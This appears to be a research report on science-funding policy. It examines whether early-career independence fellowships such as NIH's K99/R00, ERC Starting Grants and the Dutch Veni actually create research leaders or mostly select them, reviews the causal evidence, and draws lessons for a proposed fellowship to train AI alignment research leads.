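# Academic independence fellowships as precedents for producing alignment research leads

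## What an independence fellowship is and what it is meant to produce

An independence fellowship is an award meant to move a researcher from working under a supervisor to directing their own research. Governments, foundations and universities offer these awards, mostly to scientists in the first years after the doctorate. An award may provide a salary, money to hire a team, or a few years without duties. Well-known examples include the K99/R00 award of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Starting Grants of the European Research Council (ERC), Germany's Emmy Noether groups and Harvard's junior fellowships. These fellowships matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend, because a young field has to produce its own research leads, who set an agenda and direct others' work on it in any kind of organisation.

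### From PhD to principal investigator

A scientific career in a university usually starts with a PhD, which is several years of research under a supervisor. In many fields the next step is a postdoc, a temporary job, nominally for further training, in a more senior scientist's group. The senior scientist, called the principal investigator (PI), sets the group's direction and is responsible for its money and staff. To become a PI, a postdoc needs an institution to offer them a post. In the United States this is generally a tenure-track post, which becomes permanent if the holder passes a review after some years.

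Far more researchers become postdocs than go on to permanent academic posts. *MERCI (Monitoring European Research Council's Implementation of Excellence)* (Huber, Wegner and Neufeld, 2015), an evaluation of the ERC's Starting Grants, attributes this to a sharp rise in temporary postdoc positions in Europe and the United States since the 1970s, while permanent faculty positions have increased only moderately. The National Research Council's *Bridges to Independence* (2005), written by a committee advising NIH, states that there were not enough tenure-track posts for the available biomedical researchers and that very little the committee could recommend would suddenly produce more. Times Higher Education's *Postdoc publications 'more important for career than PhD success'* (2025) reports on a study that followed more than 45,500 postdocs in many disciplines and countries, 41 per cent of whom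 left academia. That figure includes people who left gladly as well as people who found no post, so it doesn't measure how much talent is lost to the shortage of posts.

Besides the problem with posts, postdocs often do not control their own work. The National Research Council committee found that almost all biomedical postdocs were supported by grants that NIH had made to someone else, chiefly the R01, NIH's standard grant for an independent project. The PI holding the grant could require the postdoc to spend all their time on its research plan. Yet NIH also expected people applying for their own grants to have preliminary data, so a postdoc needed some independent results to win money for independent work.

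Researchers wait a long time for their own funding. Investigators under 40 received more than half of NIH's competitive research awards in 1980 and fewer than 17 per cent in 2003. The committee found that the median age at which PhD researchers got their first NIH research grant was 42 in 2002, and NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) still puts the median for a first R01 or its equivalent at about 42. The two figures cover slightly different groups, but they show no sign that the wait has shortened. Grants have also become harder to win recently. NIH (2026) reports a 29.8 per cent success rate in fiscal 2023 for early-stage investigators, meaning researchers near the start of their careers who have not yet won a major NIH grant. The rate had fallen to 18.5 per cent by fiscal 2025, according to the university association AAU, which points to NIH's practice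 of committing several years of a grant's money at once.

### Apprentices, colleagues and masters

Biomedical scientists long defined independence as holding a tenure-track post and a first R01, a definition the National Research Council committee rejected as outdated. The committee called investigators independent if they are free to define the problem or to choose or develop the best way of attacking it, whether they work alone, lead a group or belong to a consortium. This definition suits alignment, where much of the work is done in companies and non-profit organisations that have no tenure track. It is also loose, since someone who has never directed anybody can meet it.

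The sociologists Laudel and Gläser (2007), in *From apprentice to colleague*, use a finer scale. In the summary that Huber and colleagues give, a researcher's career in the scientific community has four stages:

1. The apprentice works under supervision.
2. The colleague does independent research and adds to what the community knows.
3. The master mentors apprentices.
4. The member of the elite strongly influences the direction in which knowledge develops.

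According to Laudel and Gläser, colleagues can judge whether the field's existing knowledge is relevant and reliable, and acquire the parts they need. Colleagues can also spot a gap, turn it into a question, and estimate whether they have the means to answer it. They can then answer it, with collaborators if necessary, and publish, all without having to direct anyone else.

Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Junior research groups* lists four tasks for the leader of such a group: independent research on a defined topic, raising outside money, supervising doctoral candidates and staff, and teaching. A good postdoc has done research for years but may never have supervised anyone. The National Research Council committee complained that many of the skills a PI needs were badly taught to postdocs, or possibly never mentioned to them, and it asked universities to offer training in laboratory and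 project management, grant writing and mentoring. An excellent researcher can be a poor group leader, and more years of solitary research, however free, may not help.

So if alignment is short of research leads, it is short of what Laudel and Gläser call masters. A programme that turned fifty apprentices into fifty self-directed individual researchers would give the field more papers and perhaps some new ideas, but hardly any more places for newcomers to learn the work. The two terms do not match exactly, because a master mentors, while a research lead also chooses what the group works on. In a small field, someone whose agenda others adopt may already be doing what Laudel and Gläser reserve for the elite.

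The move from apprentice to colleague is also more gradual than the numbered stages suggest. Laudel and Gläser describe each researcher as having three careers at once, a cognitive one, one in the scientific community and one in the organisations that employ them. These can progress at different speeds, so peers may treat someone as an equal who is still on an assistant's contract. In a pilot study of early-career researchers in Australia, they found that such mismatches prolong the transition. A successful PhD and a research-intensive phase before ordinary academic employment helped researchers most in completing it, and the main obstacle was lack of time for research.

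That last result may not apply outside universities. The interviews came from a larger project that had concentrated on staff who both taught and did research, and such people could be expected to say they lacked time. A researcher at an alignment non-profit who doesn't lecture may lack something different, such as computing power or an experienced person to argue with. Laudel and Gläser's broader conclusion does carry over. They argue that ordinary university jobs no longer give beginners the conditions for becoming independent, which they call a "market failure", and that the transition is moving into the years between the PhD and the first academic post.

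### Protected space

Fellowships occupy those years and offer what the sociologist Richard Whitley calls protected space. Huber and colleagues summarise this as a defined period in which researchers decide for themselves how to use their research capacities, with no superior intervening and no obligation to justify the work to their community straight away. Its three dimensions are capacity (the time, material resources and knowledge that independent research takes), time (how long the freedom lasts) and thematic scope (the range within which the researcher may pursue a new idea).

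The reasoning behind protected space is that difficult problems take years and learning a new method reduces publications in the short run, so a researcher who must show results every few months will avoid both. A researcher with protected space can take on this slower work and later publish papers that persuade the field to accept them as a colleague. Protected time is narrower. It means working hours that the host institution (the organisation that employs the fellow and provides workspace and administration) guarantees for the fellow's own research. Fellows whose mentor still steers their choice of topic can have plenty of protected time but little protected space.

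Real schemes are strong on some of the three dimensions and weak on others. Under the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Nomination Procedure*, junior fellows have three years in which they may not teach and need not report or publish. They can study almost any subject but get no research budget, though those in certain fields can apply to a university fund for up to $50,000. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, provides far more capacity but requires an account sooner. Its Emmy Noether groups run for six years, but under DFG (2021) guidelines it commits the money for three and releases the rest only after a successful evaluation.

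Whitley's three dimensions describe freedom, which prepares fellows to be independent colleagues. They cover other people only to the extent that a fellow's material resources pay for them. A scheme could therefore do well on all three and still give its fellows no practice in directing anyone.

### What the schemes supply

Independence fellowships differ so much that an average over them would mean little. A useful way to sort them is by what each mainly provides.

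The NIH's K99/R00 award gives a postdoc up to two years of further work with a mentor (the K99 phase), then up to three years of independent funding (the R00 phase). NIH releases the independent funding only if the fellow has secured a tenure-track or equivalent post, and it expects the fellow to accept one by the end of the mentored phase. Support in the mentored phase varies by NIH institute. For instance, NIH lists a salary of up to $100,000 a year at its cancer institute and up to $60,000 for most fellows at its arthritis institute. For applications due from 12 October 2027, NIH will replace the K99 with a "Career Transition to Research Independence Award", the KT1/R00, which keeps the limit of four years' postdoctoral experience (NIH, 2026).

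The European Research Council (ERC) offers a single PI up to €1.5 million over five years to lead a research team on any topic, according to its *Information for Applicants to the Starting and Consolidator Grant Calls* (2026). In mathematics and the humanities, where people often work alone, the team may be just the PI. The ERC has just extended eligibility to ten years after the PhD because, as it explains in *Applying for an ERC grant in the 2027 competitions* (2026), chances of independence come at different stages in different countries and disciplines.

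The DFG's *Emmy Noether Programme* lets postdocs and some junior professors lead their own research group for six years, with the stated aim of qualifying them for a professorship. According to the DFG's *FAQ*, funding has no upper limit and can cover the leader's own position as well as staff. Several American institutes run similar programmes in-house, including the Whitehead Institute and the Janelia Research Campus, which both appear on a partial list of programmes for independent research fellows kept by the University of California, San Francisco. The NIH's Early Independence Award lets exceptional young scientists skip the postdoc and open a laboratory soon after the doctorate.

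Societies of junior fellows pay people to think and require almost nothing in return. This report uses Harvard's as the model. Nobody can apply to it; a former teacher or another scholar who knows the candidate's work has to nominate them.

The Sloan Research Fellowship, from a private American foundation, offers a modest sum and considerable prestige. The Sloan Foundation's *2026 Fellows* (2026) lists 126 winners, each of whom receives $75,000 for any expense that supports their research.

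| Scheme | Career stage | Sum | Length | Post included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH K99/R00 (bridge) | Postdoc, at most 4 years' experience | Salary and research costs, varying by institute; then up to $249,000 a year, overheads included | Up to 2 + 3 years | No; the fellow must find one to unlock the last 3 years |
| ERC Starting Grant (team money) | Up to 10 years after PhD | Up to €1.5 million; up to €1 million extra, or €2 million for those moving to Europe | 5 years | No permanent post; a host institution must back the application |
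| Emmy Noether (group) | Normally up to 4 years after doctorate, with 2 as a postdoc | No upper limit | 6 years, with a review after 3 | Yes, as group leader, for the fixed term |
| Harvard junior fellowship (time) | Around the end of the PhD | $101,000 stipend in the first year (2025–26); no research budget | 3 years | Paid fellowship only; no faculty post |
| Sloan Research Fellowship (label) | Tenure-track faculty without tenure | $75,000 | 2 years | The holder already has one |

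Candidates for the Sloan Research Fellowship, which people often list beside the other awards in the table, must already be on the tenure track and have a regular teaching obligation, according to Western University's *Sloan Research Fellowships 2027*. Sloan Fellows have therefore moved from postdoc to PI before they apply, so the fellowship cannot have made them PIs.

Eligibility rules are a good guide to which step a funder is paying for. NIH withdraws a K99/R00 from any candidate who becomes independent before the award is made, and the DFG turns away applicants who already meet the requirements for a professorship, reasoning that the programme has nothing left to achieve for them. By contrast, the ERC expects applicants to have already shown evidence of potential for independence, such as an important publication without their PhD supervisor, according to CORDIS's *ERC Starting Grants*.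 Such applicants are well on the way to being colleagues, and the grant pays for their attempt to become masters.

### Making leaders or finding them

Holders of these awards often go on to run laboratories, but this is limited evidence that the awards work, because funders choose people who already look likely to become lab leaders. UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026) reports that the ERC funded 421 of 4,807 proposals. People selected this competitively would probably have done well with another grant or without one.

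The selection effect is the part of fellows' later success that comes from who they were when the panel chose them, and the treatment effect is the part that the award caused. The treatment effect includes certification, which comes from the award's name rather than its money or time. For example, a hiring committee might interview a candidate because it sees the award on their CV. Certification from one grant can also help a researcher win the next. Huber and colleagues connect prestigious grants with what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, in which early success raises the chance of later success beyond what ability explains.

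To separate these effects, researchers often compare near-winners and near-losers, the applicants whom reviewers ranked just above and just below the funding line. These applicants should be much alike, so a large gap between their later careers is evidence that the award made a difference. Regression discontinuity is the statistical method that builds on this comparison.

The main question about academic independence fellowships is whether they create independent leaders or mostly identify people who would have led anyway. Someone designing a similar scheme for alignment also has to ask which features would still work when the host may be a company or a non-profit, the fellowship doesn't lead to a tenure-track post, and the field needs research leads more than it needs more researchers.

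## Judging whether a fellowship makes leaders or only finds them

Selection and certification are two possible reasons why a fellow goes on to run a research group. A third is that the award's money and time let the fellow do work that would otherwise have been impossible. Certification and these resources together make up the treatment effect.

The certification a fellowship provides can keep helping a recipient's career long after the funding ends. *And the award goes to…the Matthew Effect* compares this process to compound interest, because recognition brings opportunities that make a scientist more productive, and that productivity brings further rewards. Two people of similar ability could end up with very different careers because one won a prize and the other was a finalist.

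Each explanation leads to different expectations about what happens after the award:

| If the main cause is | Near-winners and near-losers | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | They do equally well | Winners as a whole do better than losers, but they already did before the award |
| Resources | Near-winners pull ahead, most of all where losers cannot find other money | Output rises first, and posts and grants follow |
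| Certification | Near-winners get more of the grants and posts that committees hand out | Output need not rise before the grants and posts arrive |

Most awards probably work in more than one way, and some outcomes are hard to attribute to just one of them. If winners apply for their next grant more often than losers do, the salary may have kept them in research, or they may have taken the award as a sign that they were good enough to try again.

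### Comparing people on either side of the line

Non, van Honk and colleagues (2022), in *Getting off to a flying start*, give an unusually clear example of regression discontinuity. They studied the Rubicon grant, with which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) sends researchers abroad for up to two years soon after the PhD. Their method had four steps:

1. **Rank the applicants.** Committees scored the applications, and NWO funded them from the best downwards until the money ran out. In each competition, Non and colleagues gave the lowest-ranked winner rank 0, the next winner up rank 1, the best loser rank −1, and so on. They then pooled 74 competitions.
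2. **Check that the line is fair.** Applicants' earlier publications, citations and co-authors improved gradually with rank and didn't jump at the line. Nobody could arrange to land just above it either, because its position depended on what the better-ranked applicants' trips would cost, which NWO worked out after the scoring.
3. **Keep the people near the line.** The main analysis covers the 873 applicants ranked from −4 to 3.
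4. **Measure the jump.** Better-ranked people tend to do better with or without a grant, so the method fits one trend among the losers and another among the winners, and measures the gap between the two at the line.

In symbols, the last step estimates

Y = α + γW + β₁R(1 − W) + β₂RW + δZ + ε

where Y is an outcome such as the number of papers, R is the applicant's rank, and W is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The terms β₁ and β₂ are the two trends, Z stands for characteristics such as discipline and earlier publications, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The number of interest is γ, the difference between the lowest-ranked winners and what the losers' trend would lead one to expect at the same rank.

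For Rubicon, γ was statistically indistinguishable from zero on every outcome: leaving academia, publications, citations and new co-authors. Non and colleagues suggest that unsuccessful applicants found other ways to start an academic career.

This null result is weaker evidence against an effect than it sounds. The estimated effect on publications is about one extra paper over five years, with a margin of error from about one paper fewer to three more. Applicants near the cutoff published about ten papers on average, so that range includes a gain of a fifth, which would be a good result for a two-year grant. In the sample, 14 per cent of unsuccessful applicants had stopped publishing within five years, compared with 6 per cent of winners. Most of that gap disappeared when Non and colleagues adjusted for rank and earlier record, but with so few people the method could easily miss a modest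 effect.

Regression discontinuity also estimates the effect only for applicants near the funding cutoff, however much data there is. Top-ranked applicants might gain more than marginal ones because they have better ideas to spend the money on, or less because somebody else would have funded them. In *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) found no gain in output at the cutoff but, using a different method, some gains among top-ranked applicants. The estimate at the cutoff is useful to a funder deciding whether to add ten more fellowships, since marginal applicants would get them, but it may be much too high or much too low for a funder deciding whether to run a scheme at all.

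### The Dutch Veni grant

The same council also runs the Veni, a grant of €250,000 for researchers who have recently finished their PhDs. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners in Veni competitions (near-winners) with the two highest-ranked losers (near-losers). Of the near-winners, 26 per cent went on to win a Vidi, NWO's mid-career grant of up to €800,000, against 10 per cent of the near-losers. Over eight years the near-winners received about €180,000 more than the near-losers from four large Dutch and European competitions, not counting the Veni itself, which brought their total to more than twice that of the near-losers. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after the competition, 28 per cent of the near-winners were full professors, against 19 per cent of the near-losers, so winning had raised the chance of a professorship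 by nearly half.

Differences in ability are an unlikely cause, because no other neighbouring groups in the ranking differed significantly in their later funding. More or better papers don't seem to be the cause either, since publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) showed no jump at the funding line after the award. Bol and colleagues think recognition for winning is a likely cause, though they say the Veni may also have given winners time to write a better Vidi proposal.

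Part of the effect arose because near-winners were more likely to apply for a Vidi. Among them, 59 per cent applied, against 40 per cent of near-losers, and most of the near-losers who didn't apply had not left academia or the country. About 44 per cent of the near-winners who applied won a Vidi (26 out of 59), against 25 per cent of the near-losers who applied (10 out of 40). If near-losers had applied as often as near-winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a Vidi instead of 10. The difference in application rates therefore explains roughly 5 points of the 16-point gap in Vidi wins.

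Freek Ruesink and Mariëlle Non (2019) disagreed. They reanalysed the data for only those people who had applied for both grants, and found a less clear jump at the line. They concluded that applicants' own decisions were the main cause of the Veni effect and perhaps the only one. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2019) replied in *Winnaarseffect bij NWO niet alleen verklaard door aanvragen* ("Winner's effect at NWO not explained by applying alone") that the method depends on near-winners and near-losers being alike. They are alike when they apply for the Veni, but those who later apply for a Vidi probably are not. A near-loser with a middling idea or CV tends to give up, while an equivalent near-winner applies. The remaining near-losers are then the stronger group, which makes the benefit of having won look smaller than it is.

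If Bol and colleagues are right, funders could stop treating earlier awards as evidence of merit, a practice Bol questions in the University of Amsterdam (2018) announcement of the study. They could also tell near-losers how close they came, which costs nothing and might persuade some of them to apply again.

### The same question across 14 programmes

The Veni is one grant in one small country, but *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeats the test on a much larger scale. It uses 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. The paper is by researchers from the Research on Research Institute in London and several universities and funders.

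Of the applicants who won early-career funding, 26 per cent later won more from the same funder, against 15 per cent of those who lost. Most of that 11-point gap is due to selection. Among the five winners and five losers closest to each funding cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, and the replication team estimates the effect at about 3 points (it looks like 2 because the percentages are rounded). So only about a quarter of the raw gap remains when similar applicants are compared. Even the 3 points are uncertain, since the analysis leaves a probability of about 9 per cent that the narrow winners had no advantage.

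To cover applicants far from the funding line, the team built a statistical model in which each applicant has a hidden "quality", inferred from review scores and citations. For applicants of average quality, 36 per cent of winners and 29 per cent of losers had applied again within five years. Reviewers did not give earlier winners higher scores. If anything, they scored them slightly lower, though this depended on the funder and the model's assumptions. The advantage therefore came mostly from winners applying more often, which is closer to Ruesink and Non's view than to Bol and colleagues'. Near the funding line, winning did not raise the citation impact of applicants' later papers, which agrees with the Veni and Rubicon results.

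The average hides large differences between funders. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 46 per cent of winners and 14 per cent of losers in Luxembourg got later funding, compared with 38 per cent of winners and 50 per cent of losers at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. The team points out that the Luxembourg funder actively encourages its winners to apply again, while the Canadian one offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants it could not fund. These explanations are plausible but based on few people. If they are correct, a funder has some control over how much a narrow loss hurts an applicant's chances of later funding.

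The team could follow applicants only within a single funder, so it counted rejected applicants who won money elsewhere or moved abroad as having won nothing. Even the small effect it found may therefore be an overestimate.

Small schemes will struggle to measure their own effects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the Veni's (10 against 26 per cent), a conventional test would need about 90 people on each side of the funding line. To detect a rise from 18 to 21 per cent, it would need about 2,700. An alignment fellowship that picks ten people a year could not detect the smaller effect within any useful period, so its funder would have to rely on evidence from larger schemes and on careful case histories.

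### When the score does not decide

The economists Jacob and Lefgren published two studies of NIH funding in 2011. In the first, as Ghirelli and colleagues summarise it, winning an NIH research grant had no significant effect on publications or citations over the next five years but did raise the chance of later funding, much like the Veni. The second covered the National Research Service Award (NRSA) postdoctoral fellowship, which supports a postdoc in a mentor's laboratory. Using regression discontinuity, Jacob and Lefgren found that winners published about 20 per cent more over five years.

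Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that the method does not suit this fellowship. Peer reviewers score the applications, but staff at each NIH institute weigh the scores against the institute's priorities and the quality of the training offered, and the director or a delegate makes the final choice. Between 1996 and 2008, about one in eight decisions went against the order of the scores, and in some rounds one in five did. Jacob and Lefgren also grouped applicants by institute and year, although the institutes decide in several rounds each year.

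Regression discontinuity can cope with some exceptions to the cutoff, because its "fuzzy" form only requires the chance of winning to jump there. But Heggeness and colleagues concluded from records and interviews with NIH staff that institutes used so much discretion that there was often no real cutoff. If staff pass over a well-scored applicant because of something that also affects the applicant's prospects, winners and losers with similar scores no longer differ only by luck. The same caution applies to the K99/R00 award, which also comes from NIH institutes.

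Heggeness and colleagues instead matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores, had applied to the same institute and were similar in age, degree and other respects. In their sample of 14,276 applicants, 20.4 per cent of winners later won an R01 or its equivalent, against 12.2 per cent of the others. Matching reduced this gap of about 8 points to between 2.6 and 4.6 points. For any NIH research project grant, the gap after matching was between 4.0 and 6.3 points. Winners were also more likely to apply for such a grant at least once.

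These results are encouraging for someone designing a fellowship, because holding an R01 is much closer to leading a group than publishing another paper is. But they are less secure than results from a clean regression discontinuity would be. Matching removes only recorded differences, so if staff noticed promise that the records missed, the estimate still includes some selection. This is less worrying because Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, an earlier study of the same fellowship, found that peer review predicted later independence better than staff discretion did. The estimate also depends on the matching method. In a more closely balanced sample matched on score alone, the gain in R01s was 1 point and indistinguishable from zero.

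Heggeness and colleagues suggest that the fellowship might help because fellows learn from writing their own proposal, which postdocs on a mentor's grant may never have to do. But the losers had written proposals too, so this can't explain why winners did better. The competition could still help everyone who enters. Ghirelli and colleagues describe a study by Ayoubi and colleagues of a Swiss programme for interdisciplinary projects, in which applicants' publications rose by 43 per cent and winning added nothing further. People often apply when their work is already going well, so some of that rise would have happened without the competition. Any part that the competition did cause would not show up in a comparison of winners with losers.

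### Whether an early setback helps

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, reported that scientists who narrowly miss a grant can go on to produce more highly cited work than those who narrowly win one. They compared 561 near-winners with 623 near-losers among junior scientists who applied for R01s between 1990 and 2005. The two groups had indistinguishable records beforehand. Losing narrowly gave an applicant a 12.6 per cent chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. But the near-losers who stayed published as many papers as the near-winners, and in the first five years 16.1 per cent of their papers were among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year, against 13.3 per cent of the near-winners' papers.

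The near-losers may have done better because failure taught them something or strengthened their resolve, or because it drove out the weaker ones and left a better group. To test the second explanation, Wang and colleagues removed near-winners from the comparison, starting with those who had published many papers but few hits, until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The remaining near-losers still did better. Wang and colleagues concluded that the loss of weaker scientists could not fully explain the gap and that an early setback appears to improve the people who persevere.

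The replication team found the same pattern at first. Among people near the line who applied again five years later, the papers near-losers had published in between drew 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for near-winners. But the team argues that this gap can appear without anyone improving, because people who choose to apply again are no longer a fair sample of the two groups. Bol and colleagues had raised the same objection against Ruesink and Non.

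Removing weaker near-winners does not solve the problem, as a simplified version of the team's simulation shows. Suppose 100 near-winners and 100 near-losers are equally good as groups. Twenty near-winners apply again regardless of how well their work is going, while only the 10 best near-losers do. Discarding the weaker half of the 20 near-winners leaves 10 people in each group. The remaining near-winners are the better half of a random sample, so they average about the 75th percentile. The near-losers are the top 10 of 100, so they average about the 95th and look far better, although losing did not help them.

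Other results from the replication support this reading. When the team counted everyone near the line, including those who never applied again, near-winners and near-losers had similar citation impact after the first competition. The gap was also absent for every funder when the second application came ten years later instead of five. A journal reviewer noted that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seemed to account for the whole pattern.

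In support of Wang and colleagues, near-winners and near-losers among the R01 applicants who stayed had similar records before the competition, which one would not expect if only the best near-losers had remained. The replication did not include NIH, so it cannot settle what happened there. Still, selective reapplication explains more of the findings with fewer assumptions, and a funder should not count on rejection to improve anybody. The result on leaving is firmer because it covers everyone who applied. For a field short of research leads, losing one in eight near-losers is a serious problem, even if those who remain write excellent papers.

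### Where losers can find other money

Winning a grant seldom raises output, which is odd if grants pay for research that people could not otherwise do. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that rejected applicants find other money. If so, comparing applicants just above and below the funding cutoff measures the difference between this grant and the next best option. That difference may be small even if having no money at all would be disastrous.

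The R01 data are consistent with part of this. An R01 was worth $1.3 million on average over five years, but near-losers received only $0.29 million less from NIH than near-winners over that period, and the difference disappeared in the next five years. Presumably many near-losers won a later NIH competition. Wang and colleagues found no sign that they made up the difference with money from other agencies, although funding records would miss scientists who worked on a colleague's grant.

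A better test is to look at places with few other funders, where winning should matter more. Ghirelli and colleagues review three such studies:

- Ganguli (2017) examined cash grants to individual scientists in the former Soviet Union, at a time when they had no alternative source of funding. Winners published about two more papers over three years, stayed in science longer and were less likely to emigrate.
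- Benavente and colleagues (2012) studied Chile's national research fund, practically the only national source of research money at the time. Winners published about two more papers, but their papers drew no more citations than losers' papers.
- Chudnovsky and colleagues (2008) studied a similar fund in Argentina and found one additional publication over five years, with a stronger effect among younger scientists.

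All three fit the explanation but do not prove it. Two extra papers may be a large or modest gain, depending on how much these scientists usually published. The Argentine study compared changes over time among winners and losers, which deals less well with selection than a comparison at a funding line. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports no effect of Russian grants on young medical researchers' publications or citations. That would count against the explanation if those researchers had few other options, but it is uncertain whether they did. The Veni is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Bol and colleagues describe the programme it belongs to as the primary funding source for young Dutch scientists, so losing should have reduced near-losers' output, but it did not.

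Perhaps alternatives matter more for whether people stay in research than for how much they publish. Applicants who narrowly missed an R01 left NIH more often, Soviet scientists without grants left science sooner, and unsuccessful NRSA applicants were less likely to ever apply for a research project grant. Unsuccessful Rubicon applicants, who apparently had other routes into academic work, were not clearly more likely to stop publishing.

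An alignment funder should therefore first find out what applicants who narrowly miss out would probably do instead. If most would join an AI company's safety team and lead projects there within a few years, a fellowship would mainly change where they work. If most would go back to their supervisor's topic or leave the field, it could add research leads. A funder can learn a good deal at little expense by asking applicants what they will do if they are rejected and checking a few years later what they did.

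## Carrying a postdoc into a faculty post: the NIH K99/R00 award

NIH launched the K99/R00 award in 2006, when biomedical scientists were becoming independent at increasingly older ages. NIH withholds most of the money, which funds the R00 phase, until a host institution gives the fellow a faculty post. Many other fellowships pay a salary and leave the fellow to find the next job. NIH made about 234 awards a year between 2008 and 2021, and the programme costs up to $250 million a year.

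### From application to laboratory

Candidates must have no more than four years of postdoctoral experience and still be working under a mentor. NIH excludes anyone who has already held an independent research post in academia or industry. Signs of independence include a start-up package, dedicated research space, and the right to hire postdocs or supervise graduate students. A postdoc whose institute already lets them run a small team may therefore be ineligible.

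Candidates must also show that they need at least one more year of mentoring. They have to persuade reviewers that they aren't ready for a faculty post yet but will probably win one within about two years. This rule keeps out some people who would have become PIs anyway, and few fellowships try to do that so directly.

One application covers both phases. The candidate describes the research planned for each and explains how they will separate their work from the mentor's. The mentor must state which parts of the project the candidate may take along, which settles a possible dispute before the candidate leaves.

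In the K99 phase, fellows have at least 75 per cent of their working time for research and career development. The National Cancer Institute limits research funding to a modest $30,000 a year on top of salary (*The NCI K99/R00*), and NIH expects the mentor to cover the project's other costs. Fellows have more say over their work than ordinary postdocs, but they still depend on their mentors' grants and get little practice in managing people.

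To receive the R00, the fellow must accept a full-time assistant professorship or its equivalent before the K99 ends. The new host institution then sends NIH an updated plan, which NIH staff check without another round of peer review. NIH rarely extends the K99 beyond two years, though it may do so for a fellow who has had faculty interviews and is waiting for a decision. A non-profit institute or company can also qualify as the host if the appointment allows the fellow to do independent research and apply for NIH grants as a PI.

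If the host charges overheads of 50 per cent, about $166,000 of the R00's maximum of $249,000 a year remains for research. The fellow can now pay a postdoc, technician or laboratory manager, so at this stage the scheme helps them become what Laudel and Gläser call a master. The R00 is still a starter grant, however. R01s and the NIH awards counted as equivalent to them averaged about $601,000 in fiscal 2023, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026).

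### What the waiting money does to a hiring decision

A department that hires an assistant professor commits a post, space and a start-up package (money to equip a laboratory and hire staff) before anyone knows whether the newcomer can win grants. A K99 holder can bring up to $747,000 over three years, which the department gets only by hiring that person. Part of the sum pays overheads, so the university's administration gains as well as the laboratory. The hiring committee also knows that NIH's reviewers have approved the candidate's plans.

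NIH does not let the hiring institution use the grant as a reason to cut its usual start-up package. A K99 holder is therefore no cheaper to hire than other candidates, but brings grant money too. The award also affects what kind of job the department offers, because NIH would not release the R00 money for another temporary research post.

The deadline gives a department that wants the R00 a reason to decide quickly, but it also makes it harder for a fellow with one offer and three months of K99 left to bargain.

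Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, surveyed people who had won the institute's K99s between 2007 and 2017. Of the 193 who replied, 95 per cent said the award had helped them compete for an independent position. In follow-up interviews, some described being "highly sought after" by several institutions, while others valued being able to start a laboratory and hire postdocs. The interest from institutions could come from the award's certification of the fellow as well as from its money, but the ability to start a laboratory and hire comes from the money alone. However, recipients are poor judges of how they would have done without the award, and they have reason to think well of it.

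The award may change who gets a post without changing how many posts there are. If a department was going to appoint one person anyway, a K99 holder who gets the job takes it from somebody else. Biomedicine as a whole gains only if the department ends up with a better PI, or if the prospect of the money persuades a dean to open an extra post. Evaluations that follow individual applicants cannot detect either gain.

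### The cancer institute's evaluation

Schmidt and colleagues, most of whom worked at the cancer institute, also compared the later careers of its K99 awardees with those of three other groups. Two were made up of people who had applied for the K99 in the same years and never won it, divided by whether a review panel had discussed their proposals. NIH panels usually discuss only the better half of applications. The third group held the F32, the individual postdoctoral fellowship in the NRSA programme that Heggeness and colleagues studied. F32 fellows apply two or three years earlier in their careers, so the evaluation covered fellows from 2005 to 2015.

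Universities rarely let postdocs apply for NIH research project grants in their own name. Schmidt and colleagues therefore treated a first application as a sign that someone had become independent. They counted applications and awards through fiscal 2022.

| Group | Applied for an independent NIH grant | Won an R01-type grant | R01-type winners as a share of those who applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| K99 awardees | 89.8% | 65.6% | 73% |
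| Unfunded, proposal discussed | 55.9% | 32.4% | 58% |
| Unfunded, proposal not discussed | 47.7% | 18.6% | 39% |
| F32 fellows | 38.1% | 20.7% | 54% |

The last column follows from the other two. If the unfunded applicants whose proposals reached discussion had applied as often as the awardees, and kept their own success rate, about 52 per cent of them would have won an R01-type grant. So roughly 20 of the 33 percentage points between them and the awardees come from awardees being more likely to apply. That fits how the scheme works, because the R00 requires a faculty post, which allows its holder to apply.

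The 33 points do not measure the effect of the award. The comparison was between all the winners and all the losers in the upper half of the ranking, not only those who narrowly missed, and many of these losers were well below the funding line. Selection clearly matters, because the two unfunded groups differ by 14 points in R01-type grants although nobody in either received a K99.

Other studies give a rough idea of how much the gap might shrink. About a quarter of the raw difference remained in the comparison near the funding line in the 14 programmes, and between a third and just over half remained after matching in the NRSA study. If the same shares remained for the K99, the award would raise the chance of an R01-type grant by between 8 and 19 percentage points, and even 8 would be a substantial effect. This range is a guess, and it could be too low, since neither study covered an award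 that releases three years of money only on appointment to a faculty post.

The evaluation could also overstate the benefit to the field by counting displacement as success. If a K99 awardee gets a job that would otherwise have gone to an unsuccessful K99 applicant, the awardees gain one PI and the unsuccessful applicants lose one. The difference between the groups grows by two, but the total number of PIs stays the same.

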